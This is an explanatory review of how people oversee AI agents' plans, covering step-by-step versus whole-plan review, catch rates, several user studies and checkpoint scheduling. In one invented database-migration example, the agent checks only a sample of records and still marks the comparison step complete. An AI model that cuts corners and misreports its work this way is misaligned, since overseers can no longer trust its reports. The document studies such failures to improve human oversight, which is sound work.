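# Step-by-step review of AI agents' plans, and whether human reviewers catch the errors

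## What a reviewer of an agent's plan has to do

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal through many actions, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A mistake that a chatbot would usually only display as text can lead an agent to delete a file or leak a secret, according to *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software. Many agents therefore stop and ask a person before continuing. Often the person sees a plan, which is the agent's written statement of what it intends to do, and approves, edits or rejects it.

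A reviewer can judge a plan as a whole or piece by piece. Dividing a task, plan or argument into parts that people can judge separately is called decomposition. It is appealing because a small piece is easier to check than a large one. It is less clear whether decomposition helps people find flawed or unsafe steps, partly because studies measure different things. Some measure whether people took part in the planning and some whether they felt in control, but people can do both and still miss an error. Only some studies measure whether people caught the error.

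### A plan for moving a database

Suppose a mail-order company wants to move its customer database from a machine in its own office to a rented server, and gives the job to an agent. No record may go missing, and the web shop may be down for an hour at most. The agent looks over the old machine and writes a plan of twenty steps. A step is the smallest unit that the reviewer sees, for instance "copy the orders table". A subgoal is an intermediate result that a group of steps should reach and that somebody can check by itself. This invented plan has five:

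- a backup that restores correctly (steps 1–4)
- an empty database on the new server, with the right tables and permissions (steps 5–8)
- a complete copy of the records (steps 9–13)
- the web shop, the billing program and the newsletter program all running on the new database (steps 14–18)
- the old machine wiped and its passwords cancelled (steps 19–20)

The tool's designer decides how much goes into one step. "Copy the orders table" could stand for one command or for several hundred clicks. Chen and colleagues note that commands that bundle many small operations often leave a better log, but also make each mistake more serious, because a single command has more authority over files and programs.

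### Why plans have become long

Agents now take on work that would occupy a person for days. The usual measure of how long a task they can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

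In March 2025, the longest tasks AI models could finish were ones that take a human about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's (2026) news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The measure counts hours rather than steps, but a week-long job has more parts to check than a ten-minute one.

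Time horizons are measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Agents typically finish several times faster, according to METR, so a reviewer may have to judge work that would take a person days on the same day the agent began it. At the length of an agent's 50% horizon, about half its attempts fail, and the failures are spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer who has watched an agent succeed at one long task therefore learns less than they might hope about how it will do on the next.

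The exact figures deserve some caution. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, long plans contain more failures than the benchmark suggests, and reviewers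 have more to catch.

METR's definition of a long task covers work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what went before. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since they could easily be divided among many people. Tasks that are long in METR's sense are also the hardest to divide cleanly for review.

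### Before, during and after

Review takes the least effort before execution, when nothing has happened yet and the reviewer can strike out a step in a few seconds. But the agent wrote the plan with incomplete knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe how, in live software, the relevant facts may be hidden or already out of date when the agent forms its plan, and a request for permission may appear only later.

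Review during execution relies on checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person approves, corrects or rejects its next action. The reviewer can now see how the real database behaves and can still prevent that action. But each stop takes considerable work. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the reviewer has to judge the decision as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, follow the plan across many steps, and keep in mind the agent's goal, present state and past actions. They doubt that current interfaces support this. Their position paper draws on decades of research into automation rather than on a new experiment.

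After execution, the reviewer has the trace, which records the agent's actions and stated reasons. The trace includes information that no plan could, such as error messages and the actual number of records copied. But it comes too late to prevent any irreversible damage done during execution. If step 20 wiped the old machine and the backup turns out to be unreadable, the reviewer can only use the trace to work out how the data was lost.

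### What can be wrong with a plan

The simplest flaw is a wrong step. Step 11 copies telephone numbers into a numeric field, which removes any leading zeros. Someone who knows databases can see this from the step alone.

A reviewer has to notice missing steps as well as check the listed ones. The plan never stops the web shop from taking orders during the two-hour copy, so orders placed in that time exist only on the old machine, which step 20 then wipes. To notice this, the reviewer has to work out what a complete plan would include and compare the agent's plan with it. Approving the listed steps one at a time doesn't prompt that comparison.

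Hidden assumptions are even harder to catch. The plan names three programs that use the database, but neither the agent nor the plan mentions a fourth, which runs once a quarter to prepare the tax return. Everything the plan says may be correct, so the reviewer needs to know this fact about the company to spot the problem. The failure will appear up to three months after its cause. Chen and colleagues generally distinguish between where a failure becomes visible and where its conditions arose.

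A step can also achieve its purpose and still cause harm. Step 17 starts the newsletter program on the new database, but the program treats every customer as a new subscriber and sends 80,000 people a welcome message. A reviewer who checks only whether the step will achieve its purpose will miss this unsafe side effect and approve the step.

Other steps are safe on their own but harmful in combination. Step 3 puts the encrypted backup in a folder that outside contractors can read, which is acceptable as long as they don't have the key. Step 8 saves the key in a settings file that the same contractors can read, which would be acceptable if they had nothing to decrypt with it. The contractors can now decrypt the backup, and a reviewer can see this only by considering both steps together.

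Finally, the agent may depart from the approved plan. Step 13 is to compare every record, but that takes too long, so the agent checks a sample of a thousand and marks the step as complete. Even a careful review of the plan would not have caught this, and people seem inclined to forget that it can happen. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. One remedy they propose is to compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions.

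### Why the approval rate is a poor guide

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer identifies as flawed. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects as flawed. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves. Calibrated trust means trusting the work when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting work that is wrong.

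The table shows a problem with using the approval rate, which appeals to companies because they can read it straight from their logs. Three hypothetical reviewers each see the same 200 steps, 10 of which are flawed.

| Reviewer | Flawed steps rejected (of 10) | Sound steps rejected (of 190) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 95% | 90% | 0.5% |
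| B | 1 | 9 | 95% | 10% | 4.7% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Reviewers A and B have the same approval rate, even though A finds nearly all the errors and B finds almost none. C approves every request, as a perfect reviewer would if the plan had no flaws. The approval rate depends on the agent as much as on the reviewer. If 60 of the 200 steps were flawed, a reviewer who caught 54 of them and raised no false alarms would approve 73% of the steps.

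Measuring the catch rate is harder, because somebody has to know which items are flawed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer finds. They also suggest watching for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approvals hold steady, or a reviewer who disagrees with the agent less and less. Falling disagreement seems weak evidence by itself, since it would also occur if the agent had improved. Planted errors can show whether the agent has improved or the reviewer has become less careful. The difference also matters after the review, because developers may train later systems on people's approvals. If the approvals come from someone like C, training can favour confident, easily skimmed plans over correct ones.

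### Four links between a flaw and a catch

The argument for decomposition is that a reviewer who looks at one step can give it full attention, bring the right knowledge to it and say exactly what is wrong. For this to end in a catch, four things have to happen. The flaw must be visible in the unit on the screen. The reviewer must examine that unit rather than click past it. Having examined it, the reviewer must recognise the flaw. And somebody must act on the finding, which may fail when a deadline is close or when the reviewer is the person who wants the job finished. The chance of a catch is the product of the four:

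P(catch) = P(visible) × P(examined, if visible) × P(recognised, if visible and examined) × P(acted on, if all the rest)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the product holds even if the links are not independent. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the links trade off.

| Form of review | Visible | Examined | Recognised | Acted on | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
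| Whole plan | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Step by step, tired attention | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Step by step, full attention | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

In this example, reviewing one step at a time raises the chance of recognizing a flaw from 0.5 to 0.8. It lowers visibility to 0.8, assuming that one flaw in five lies between steps, like the backup and its key. Step-by-step review therefore does better when the reviewer is fully attentive but worse when the reviewer is tired, and attention tends to fall when nearly every step is sound. On these numbers, the two forms of review break even when the reviewer examines about 70% of the steps. If fewer than about 63% of flaws were visible within a single step, whole-plan review would do better even than a step-by-step reviewer who was fully attentive.

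The 1.0 for the whole plan is too high for some flaws. It fits the lost zeros and the exposed key, but the forgotten tax program appears nowhere in the plan, and the shortened comparison does not exist until the agent runs step 13. For flaws like these two, the first factor is zero whether the plan is reviewed whole or in pieces, so the other three factors make no difference.

Reviewing a plan step by step also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose one of the twenty steps is flawed and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps. If the judgements are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 19 sound steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. They probably are not independent, since a strict reviewer is likely to be strict throughout. False alarms would then cluster in some reviews, so a smaller share of reviews would have at least one, even with the same average number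 of false alarms per review.

Grouping the steps reduces the number of judgements. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together. If the reviewer of the database plan judged the five subgoals instead of the twenty steps, four of the five groups would be sound, and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each would give a 19% chance of at least one. But the backup and its key would still be in different groups, and the rate might not stay at 5% when each judgement covers a group of steps.

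## Editing and approving plans for everyday tasks: the Delft experiment

A reviewer of the database plan could edit it before the agent starts, or approve the agent's actions one at a time. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the University of Queensland tested both methods with 248 people (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025, *Plan-Then-Execute*).

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. About a quarter could edit the plan and then supervise each action. Another quarter could only edit, another could only supervise, and the rest left everything to the agent. Everybody did the same six tasks in random order. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, and acted in a simulation, so it moved no real money.

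### The tasks and the tools

| Task | What the agent had to do | Flaw in its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Buy 10,000 euros with dollars, then sell 5,000 dollars for euros | One step holds two actions |
| Credit card | Look up a debt, repay it from a savings card, check the bills for the next 30 days | No step to find the full card number |
| TV repair | Book a repair for 6 pm tomorrow and report the reservation number | A surplus last step that matches no available action |
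| Alarm | Set 7:30 on weekdays, but move Thursday's alarm to 8 in the evening | None |
| Flight | Book London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, and back at night | None |
| Trip | Plan a week in Japan with seven fixed sights and cheap hotels | None |

Each plan was a numbered outline with up to three levels. The agent turned each primary step (1, 2, 3) into exactly one action, such as one call to the bank's payment function. The lower levels (2.1, 2.1.1) only supplied details for that action.

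People allowed to edit the plan could rewrite the text of a step, add a step, delete a step together with everything under it, or split one primary step into two. A button showed which actions the agent had available. Once execution began, nobody could change the plan.

When a person supervised, the agent paused at every primary step and proposed an action. The person could approve it, send written feedback, or pick a different action and fill in its details by hand. After the action ran, the person could also ask the agent to try again.

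### How the experiment measured trust and quality

He and colleagues rated every plan, including the edited ones, on a five-point scale:

1. The plan does not cover what the task requires.
2. It covers the requirements but breaks the format, for instance by putting two actions in one primary step.
3. At least one step has a different purpose from the matching action in the correct sequence.
4. The steps are right, but some details are missing or wrong.
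5. The plan covers everything and gives all the details.

The researchers then asked participants whether they trusted that executing the plan could give a correct outcome. A participant had calibrated trust if they said yes to a plan rated 5, or no to a plan rated lower. After execution, the researchers asked a similar question about the execution and compared the answer with whether the result was correct.

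Calibrated trust on a flawed plan is close to a catch rate but differs in two ways. People can distrust a plan without knowing what is wrong with it, and people who repair a flawed plan and then trust it also count as calibrated. The measure therefore equals the share of people who distrusted the plan only in the groups that could not edit.

### What a reviewer had to notice in the currency task

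The currency plan had two primary steps. Step 1 was to log in to the account. Step 2 was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with substeps for buying euros (2.1) and selling dollars (2.2). Each substep had the right currency and amount and ended with a confirmation.

A bank clerk who received this plan would make both transactions. But the agent allowed only one action per primary step, so it logged in, bought the 10,000 euros and finished without selling the dollars.

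To prevent this, a reviewer had to remember the one-action rule from the tutorial, see that 2.1 and 2.2 were separate actions, and click "split step" at 2.2 so that the sale became step 3. Checking each line for errors would not have helped, because each line was correct on its own.

The agent made both transactions for just 10% of participants who could only edit the plan and 13% of those who could also supervise, or about 14 people out of 121. Average plan quality rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, about the increase expected if those 14 people had fully repaired the plan and everyone else had left it unchanged. Unfamiliarity with the tool can't fully explain the low success rate, since participants clicked "split step" 126 times over the six tasks.

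None of the people who could only supervise got a correct result. They could see that the agent had bought the euros and had nothing left to do, but they could not add a step for the sale.

### Trust hardly depended on whether the plan was sound

| Task | Distrusted the plan, among people who could not edit it | Original quality | Quality after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed) | 11–20% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
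| Credit card (flawed) | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| TV repair (flawed) | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarm (sound) | 3–6% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flight (sound) | 13–16% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip (sound) | 19% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Across the two groups that could edit plans, calibrated trust on the flawed plans ranged from 7% to 27%. These figures may include some people who had repaired the plan and rightly trusted it.

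Among participants who could not edit the plans, about 13% distrusted the flawed plans and about the same share distrusted the sound ones, averaged over three tasks each, so their distrust did not indicate which plans had a flaw. Across all participants, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was only 0.06. Trust correlated more strongly with how risky the task felt (−0.29), and people tended to trust plans less when the task felt riskier.

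He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible, since they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Microsoft researchers have seen people similarly reassured when checking finished web tasks.

The measure is a little unfair to the participants, though. The credit card plan lacked a step, yet the agent got a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so people who expected it to work were usually right. The trip plan was sound, but the agent on its own carried it out correctly only 6% of the time, and trust in that plan still counted as calibrated. The currency task gives the clearest figure, because the unedited plan never worked. Before execution, 11% of the fully automatic group and 20% of the supervising group distrusted it.

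After execution, 48% and 44% of the same two groups distrusted the outcome. So the missing sale was much easier to notice in the result than in the plan, although more than half of the participants still missed it. Stopping at every step gave the supervisors no visible advantage here over people who left the execution to the agent.

### What editing changed

Editing improved the currency plan but worsened the TV repair plan and all three plans that were sound to begin with. The quality of the credit card plan did not change significantly. Editing the alarm plan also lowered the agent's success rates, from 95% and 89% with the original plan to 75% and 82% when people could edit it.

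Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times but added steps only 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. Many of them probably cut lines that seemed redundant but contained details the agent needed to carry out an action. The interface had no undo button, and deleting a step also removed everything under it.

The more recent study *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) suggests that better editing tools would not remove the difficulty. All participants found it useful to correct a single step of a spreadsheet agent's work, but five hesitated to do so because they could not predict how the change would affect later steps.

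### What supervising changed

| Task | Fully automatic | Supervised only | Edited only | Edited and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The figures show how often the agent reached a correct result. Supervision clearly helped only with the trip. The agent usually picked the first of several itineraries, although only the second fitted the request, and then booked hotels to match its choice. A supervisor who compared the itinerary with the request could override that choice. Success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%, so more than three quarters of the supervised trips still went wrong.

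The trip error resembled the wrong steps that are easiest to catch in that it appeared at one checkpoint, the request contained everything needed to recognise it, and the supervisor had a button to fix it. The currency error met only some of these conditions.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution has more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide for agents that run on large language models (LLMs), goes further and recommends automatic planning with supervised execution for many critical systems. The Delft averages give little reason for confidence in that recommendation, since the group with this arrangement succeeded 53% of the time, against 54% with no human involvement. For the riskiest cases, the guide also recommends that an expert approve the plan first. That may be sensible, but the Delft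 participants were not experts, so we can't tell from their results whether it works.

Before the experiment, He and colleagues predicted that editing would improve the results and the calibration of trust in the plan, and that supervising would improve the results and the calibration of trust in the outcome. The data supported none of these four hypotheses. The researchers chose the sample size to detect moderate effects, so the experiment could have missed small benefits.

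The drawbacks were easier to detect. Editing increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising increased effort. People who edited were less confident in the plan, and people who supervised were less confident in the execution. Calibrated trust did not improve, which suggests that the drop in confidence was not mainly in flawed work, where it might have been a good sign.

### How far the result carries

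Some of the limits come from the agent's model, GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models and often failed even with a good plan. In 717 runs with a plan rated 5, it produced 235 wrong results, nearly half of them because it could not form a valid action. A current agent would probably do much better, so the success rates in the table are a poor guide to agents today. The gain from editing the currency plan depends on the rule of one action per primary step, which is specific to this system. Some of the harm from editing probably depends on the agent too, since a better one could fill in a detail that somebody had deleted.

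The kinds of failure may have shifted too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 11.5% of the failures users reported involved an agent departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, while only 1.8% involved a bad plan. If those shares match the failures that actually occur, approving the plan addresses only a small part of the problem. But users may have underreported bad plans, since the Delft participants seldom noticed them.

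The failure to notice flaws is a finding about human reviewers, so a better model does not make it obsolete. Only the currency flaw was specific to the plan format. Any plan can have a missing or extra step, and people distrusted plans with those flaws no more often than the one with the currency flaw. In the TV repair task, the extra step was to notify the user, and the agent responded by sending the repair request a second time.

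Other limits do affect the human result. The participants were crowd workers with no stake in the tasks, and their bonus was five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, up to 60 pence. Somebody moving their own 10,000 euros would presumably read more carefully. But half of the plans were flawed, so participants should have been more ready to expect errors than people are in ordinary use. The three flawed plans were also all for tasks that people in a pilot had rated as riskier, while the three sound plans were for the less risky tasks. This should have made participants more suspicious of the flawed plans, and it means that the experiment can't separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of a risky subject.

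A later experiment avoided the Delft experiment's old model and odd format. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with plans and drafts from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They planted a wrong step in one plan, left a necessary step out of another and put irrelevant steps into a third. Participants were generally less accurate on these three tasks than on the two with sound plans. This supports the Delft finding only weakly, because a regression that adjusted for differences between participants gave a result in the opposite direction.

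Ghosh and colleagues also tried to make people think harder about individual steps. Some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in a step, others had to say what would happen if the most critical step failed, and a third group had to do both. In direct comparisons, none of these groups was significantly more accurate than people who just clicked "Proceed". The question about assumptions led to less overreliance than the what-if question, but participants found the what-if question more helpful. In the adjusted regression, the question about assumptions had worse results than no question. The participants also came from Prolific, so the experiment doesn't show how people would review plans for their own work.

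### A smaller study, with puzzles

People sometimes judge plans better than this. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 people plans for a two-gripper robot that must carry balls between rooms. Some plans came from a classical planner, a search program whose plans were always correct. The others came from GPT-4o, and half of them were wrong. Each participant accepted or rejected two plans under each of four conditions.

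| Condition | Correct judgements (of 2) |
|---|---|
| Classical planner | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 1.38 |

The first row implies that participants wrongly rejected about 12% of correct plans. If they rejected GPT-4o's correct plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its wrong ones. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is far above the Delft figures. The difference is probably due to the puzzles. The start and the goal are on the screen, and a reader can follow the robot from room to room and see when a step is impossible, such as leaving room 1 when the robot is in room 3. Checking the plan doesn't require unstated facts about a bank's software or an agent's format.

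The gain from explanations was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence of how well people find errors, because participants were told whether each plan was correct and, if not, why. They read this before deciding and still gave the wrong answer about 12% of the time.

Refinement is closer to editing an agent's plan. Participants chose one of two lines in the plan, GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line onward, and participants then accepted or rejected the new version. In one example, restarting from step 2 produced a correct plan and restarting from step 5 an incorrect one, so it helped to know already where the plan had gone wrong. Accuracy was slightly lower than with plain GPT-4o plans and trust was slightly higher (4.45 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale), but neither difference was significant. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has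 been corrected and so check it less critically.

*Waypoint* (2026) found a similar gap between feeling and performance when it tested a tool for working out a plan together with a newer coding agent. Of 16 participants, 15 said the tool gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, and on average they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan by itself. But their scores on a comprehension quiz were not significantly different.

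## How large the steps should be and when to stop for a check

The Delft agent always turned each primary step into one action, so the experiment could not show whether larger or smaller steps would have helped. Other researchers have varied how the work is divided, or when the agent stops for a person to check it.

### Three versions of a data analysis tool

For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues built three versions of a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to analyse data by writing and running Python code.

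- The conversational version solved the whole task at once, much like ChatGPT. To change anything, the user had to send another message.
- The stepwise version worked on one subgoal at a time, such as cleaning a column. It listed its assumptions and intended actions, which the user could edit, and then wrote and ran the code for that subgoal. Only then did it propose the next one.
- The phasewise version dealt with the whole task in three phases. It listed its assumptions about the data and the desired result, then wrote a plan, then wrote the code. The user could edit each of these before moving on.

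Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each version. The researchers had altered the data so that every task contained two traps. In one task, the user wanted the five best-rated products by Nivea, but the data listed Nivea under several sub-brands and the ratings column needed cleaning. The researchers ran every task ten times on each version, and the AI never got the right answer without help.

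Participants knew their job was to find the AI's mistakes. When they said they had finished, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if an error remained. The number of hints is the experiment's closest measure of how many errors participants missed.

| Out of 36 attempts per version | Conversational | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints needed after "finished" | 13 | 10 | 8 |
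| Not solved within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The ranking of conditions by number of hints favored decomposition, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.61). With 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of this size. Task success is even weaker evidence, because participants solved 101 of the 108 tasks with an experimenter pointing out what they had missed. Completion times did not differ significantly either.

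The differences in how participants felt were clearer. They felt more in control with the stepwise and phasewise versions, and found it easier to check the results and to intervene when something went wrong. They did not feel significantly more successful. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived control and that actual control still needs to be measured.

Some of the extra control may have come from features other than decomposition. The stepwise and phasewise versions also let people edit the code and ask questions about the data in a side panel, and the conversational version did not. Participants used the panel to query the data 82 times. Comparing stepwise with phasewise mostly avoids this problem, but those two versions differed only slightly, at 8 hints against 10.

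People felt overwhelmed by the amount of information in the phasewise version, but it also displayed statistics for each column, where one participant spotted that some television dramas had the genre "Unknown", which was one of the traps. People found the stepwise version easier to concentrate on, but four of them disliked not knowing what came next. A reviewer who can't see the later subgoals also can't tell whether one of them will include a step that seems to be missing.

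One participant felt less need to validate the result because they had inspected each step, which is risky when a flaw lies between steps. Another said that editable assumptions made them more critical, whereas in the conversational version they went along with the assumptions. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues gives this second claim only mixed support, although their question about assumptions did not increase mental load.

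Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could first attempt the whole task and then let the user go through it in detail. This would suit an analysis that the user can run again, but not the database move, because the first attempt would already have wiped the old machine.

### A spreadsheet agent that stops at decisions

Pista, the agent described in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, divides its work into steps by meaning rather than by the number of actions. Its designers first had eight people try a prototype that paused at each step. They found it tedious and disruptive to go through many tiny steps, but had trouble interpreting a step that combined too many operations.

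Pista therefore stops when it changes data or a formula, or makes a decision that affects later steps. Everything needed to carry out that change belongs to the same step. If one formula fills 500 cells, the reviewer sees the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills, rather than 500 highlighted results. Under this rule, "copy the orders table" would be one step whether it took one command or several hundred clicks.

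The designers then compared Pista with a version that had none of its special features. This version made all its changes directly and summarised them afterwards. Sixteen people did one financial task with each version.

| | Plain version | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

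Participants gave significantly fuller explanations after using Pista and felt more in control. Twelve of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. The results were about equally good.

The designers also make the stronger claim that participants found errors a later review would have missed. They conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions rather than better review afterwards.

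The experiment doesn't establish this, because Pista also gave its users explanations, formulas and suggested questions, which the plain version lacked. A fair test would give the same help to people who see only the finished spreadsheet. If they found fewer errors than Pista's users, taking part in the work would plausibly explain the difference.

The count of detected issues is also hard to interpret. The researchers give no total number of errors, so there is no catch rate. The tool itself detected some of the issues. Five participants said that Pista's list of proposed requirements, shown before execution, helped them notice discrepancies they would have missed. This is useful, but it is different from a person finding an error by following each step. The report also gives no significant difference in issues detected.

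The remaining evidence is what participants themselves reported. One said that the walkthrough revealed a formatting decision they would not have thought to check. They may be right, but it is hard for people to know what they would have found in a review they never did.

A newer study, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows that changing the later review can help too. Its 20 participants checked completed agent runs that contained errors. An interactive graph of the agent's steps improved their understanding and error detection compared with having no graph. Participants succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. So if the record is good enough, reviewers can find errors that aren't visible in the final output, even if they weren't there when the agent made them.

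Pista's users also trusted it more, and one said that they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The experiment did not measure whether the steps they skimmed were correct, so it is unclear whether this was calibrated trust or the beginning of overreliance.

### The cost of interrupting and the cost of going back

Even with sensible steps, an agent doesn't need to stop after every one. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of checkpoints as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including booking a hotel, editing a picture and playing a cooking game. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check the work.

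The participants usually dealt with errors in the same order. They first checked whether the result was what they wanted. If it was not, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent what to do differently, and it redid the work from that step onward.

An early check costs time even when nothing is wrong. A late check lets the agent build more work on top of a mistake, so the reviewer has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo. Zhou and colleagues put these costs into one formula. Suppose the reviewer has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time for the rest of the task is:

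T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The time for one confirmation is c, the time to inspect one step while diagnosing is d, the time to tell the agent how to fix the error is f, and the time to redo one step is r. V(j) is the expected time remaining after step j if all later checks come at the best points. After an error at step m, the last step known to be correct is m − 1, so the formula continues from there.

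V is zero at the end of the task, so a computer can find the best schedule by working backward from the last step and choosing the best next checkpoint from each position. The times and the agent's chance of success can differ from step to step. The fixing time f doesn't affect the schedule, because the reviewer has to explain each error no matter when they find it.

### Ten steps, three schedules

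Suppose an agent edits a picture in ten steps and gets each step right 90% of the time, so that it completes all ten without an error in about 35% of runs. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. With these times, the formula puts checks after steps 4, 7 and 10, with a new calculation whenever the reviewer finds an error.

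The table gives the seconds spent confirming, diagnosing and redoing. It excludes the agent's first attempt, which takes 100 seconds, and the time spent explaining corrections.

| What goes wrong | Check after every step | Check only at the end | Check after steps 4, 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Step 2 | 123 | 116 | 76 |
| Step 9 | 123 | 67 | 66 |
| Average over all possible runs | 126 | 96 | 71 |

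If step 2 goes wrong and the only check is at the end, the reviewer spends 10 seconds noticing the error and 6 seconds inspecting two steps. The agent then needs 90 seconds to redo steps 2 to 10, and the reviewer needs another 10 to confirm the new result. With a check after step 4, the agent redoes only steps 2 to 4. If step 9 goes wrong, the earlier checks take about as much time as they save.

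Checking every step minimizes rework but is the slowest schedule here, because the reviewer makes more than ten confirmations to avoid about one long repair. The result could differ with a less reliable agent or quicker confirmations. For a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues calculated that the agent should stop for a check after nearly every step if its success rate per step is 70% or lower, and only at the end if it is 99%. When they made a few steps in the middle less reliable, the calculated schedule had more checks there.

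In the ten-step example, having some check before the end matters more than its exact position. Moving the first check one step earlier or later adds less than two seconds to the average, provided the remaining checks come at the best points. *RippleCP* (2026) reports something similar for a different kind of checkpoint, a saved state that a coding agent can return to after a failure. Almost all the benefit came from having a saved state at all, and very little from choosing where to put it.

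### What happened when people followed the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, using simulated agents with prepared errors. The tasks covered shopping, picture editing and the cooking game, and each had 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did two similar tasks in each area, one with intermediate checks and one with a single check at the end.

Intermediate checks reduced the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. The reduction was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the task took 4.5% longer when the error came late. Each confirmation was also 38% quicker on average, because people had to think about only the most recent steps.

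Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks, 7 preferred a check at the end and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

The schedule would probably save less time in ordinary use than it did in the experiment. Both tasks in each pair contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers had assumed, about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, extra checks only take time, as the first row of the example shows. The experiment also had no group with evenly spaced or randomly placed checks, so it supports checking before the end but doesn't show whether people benefit from the particular points the formula selects.

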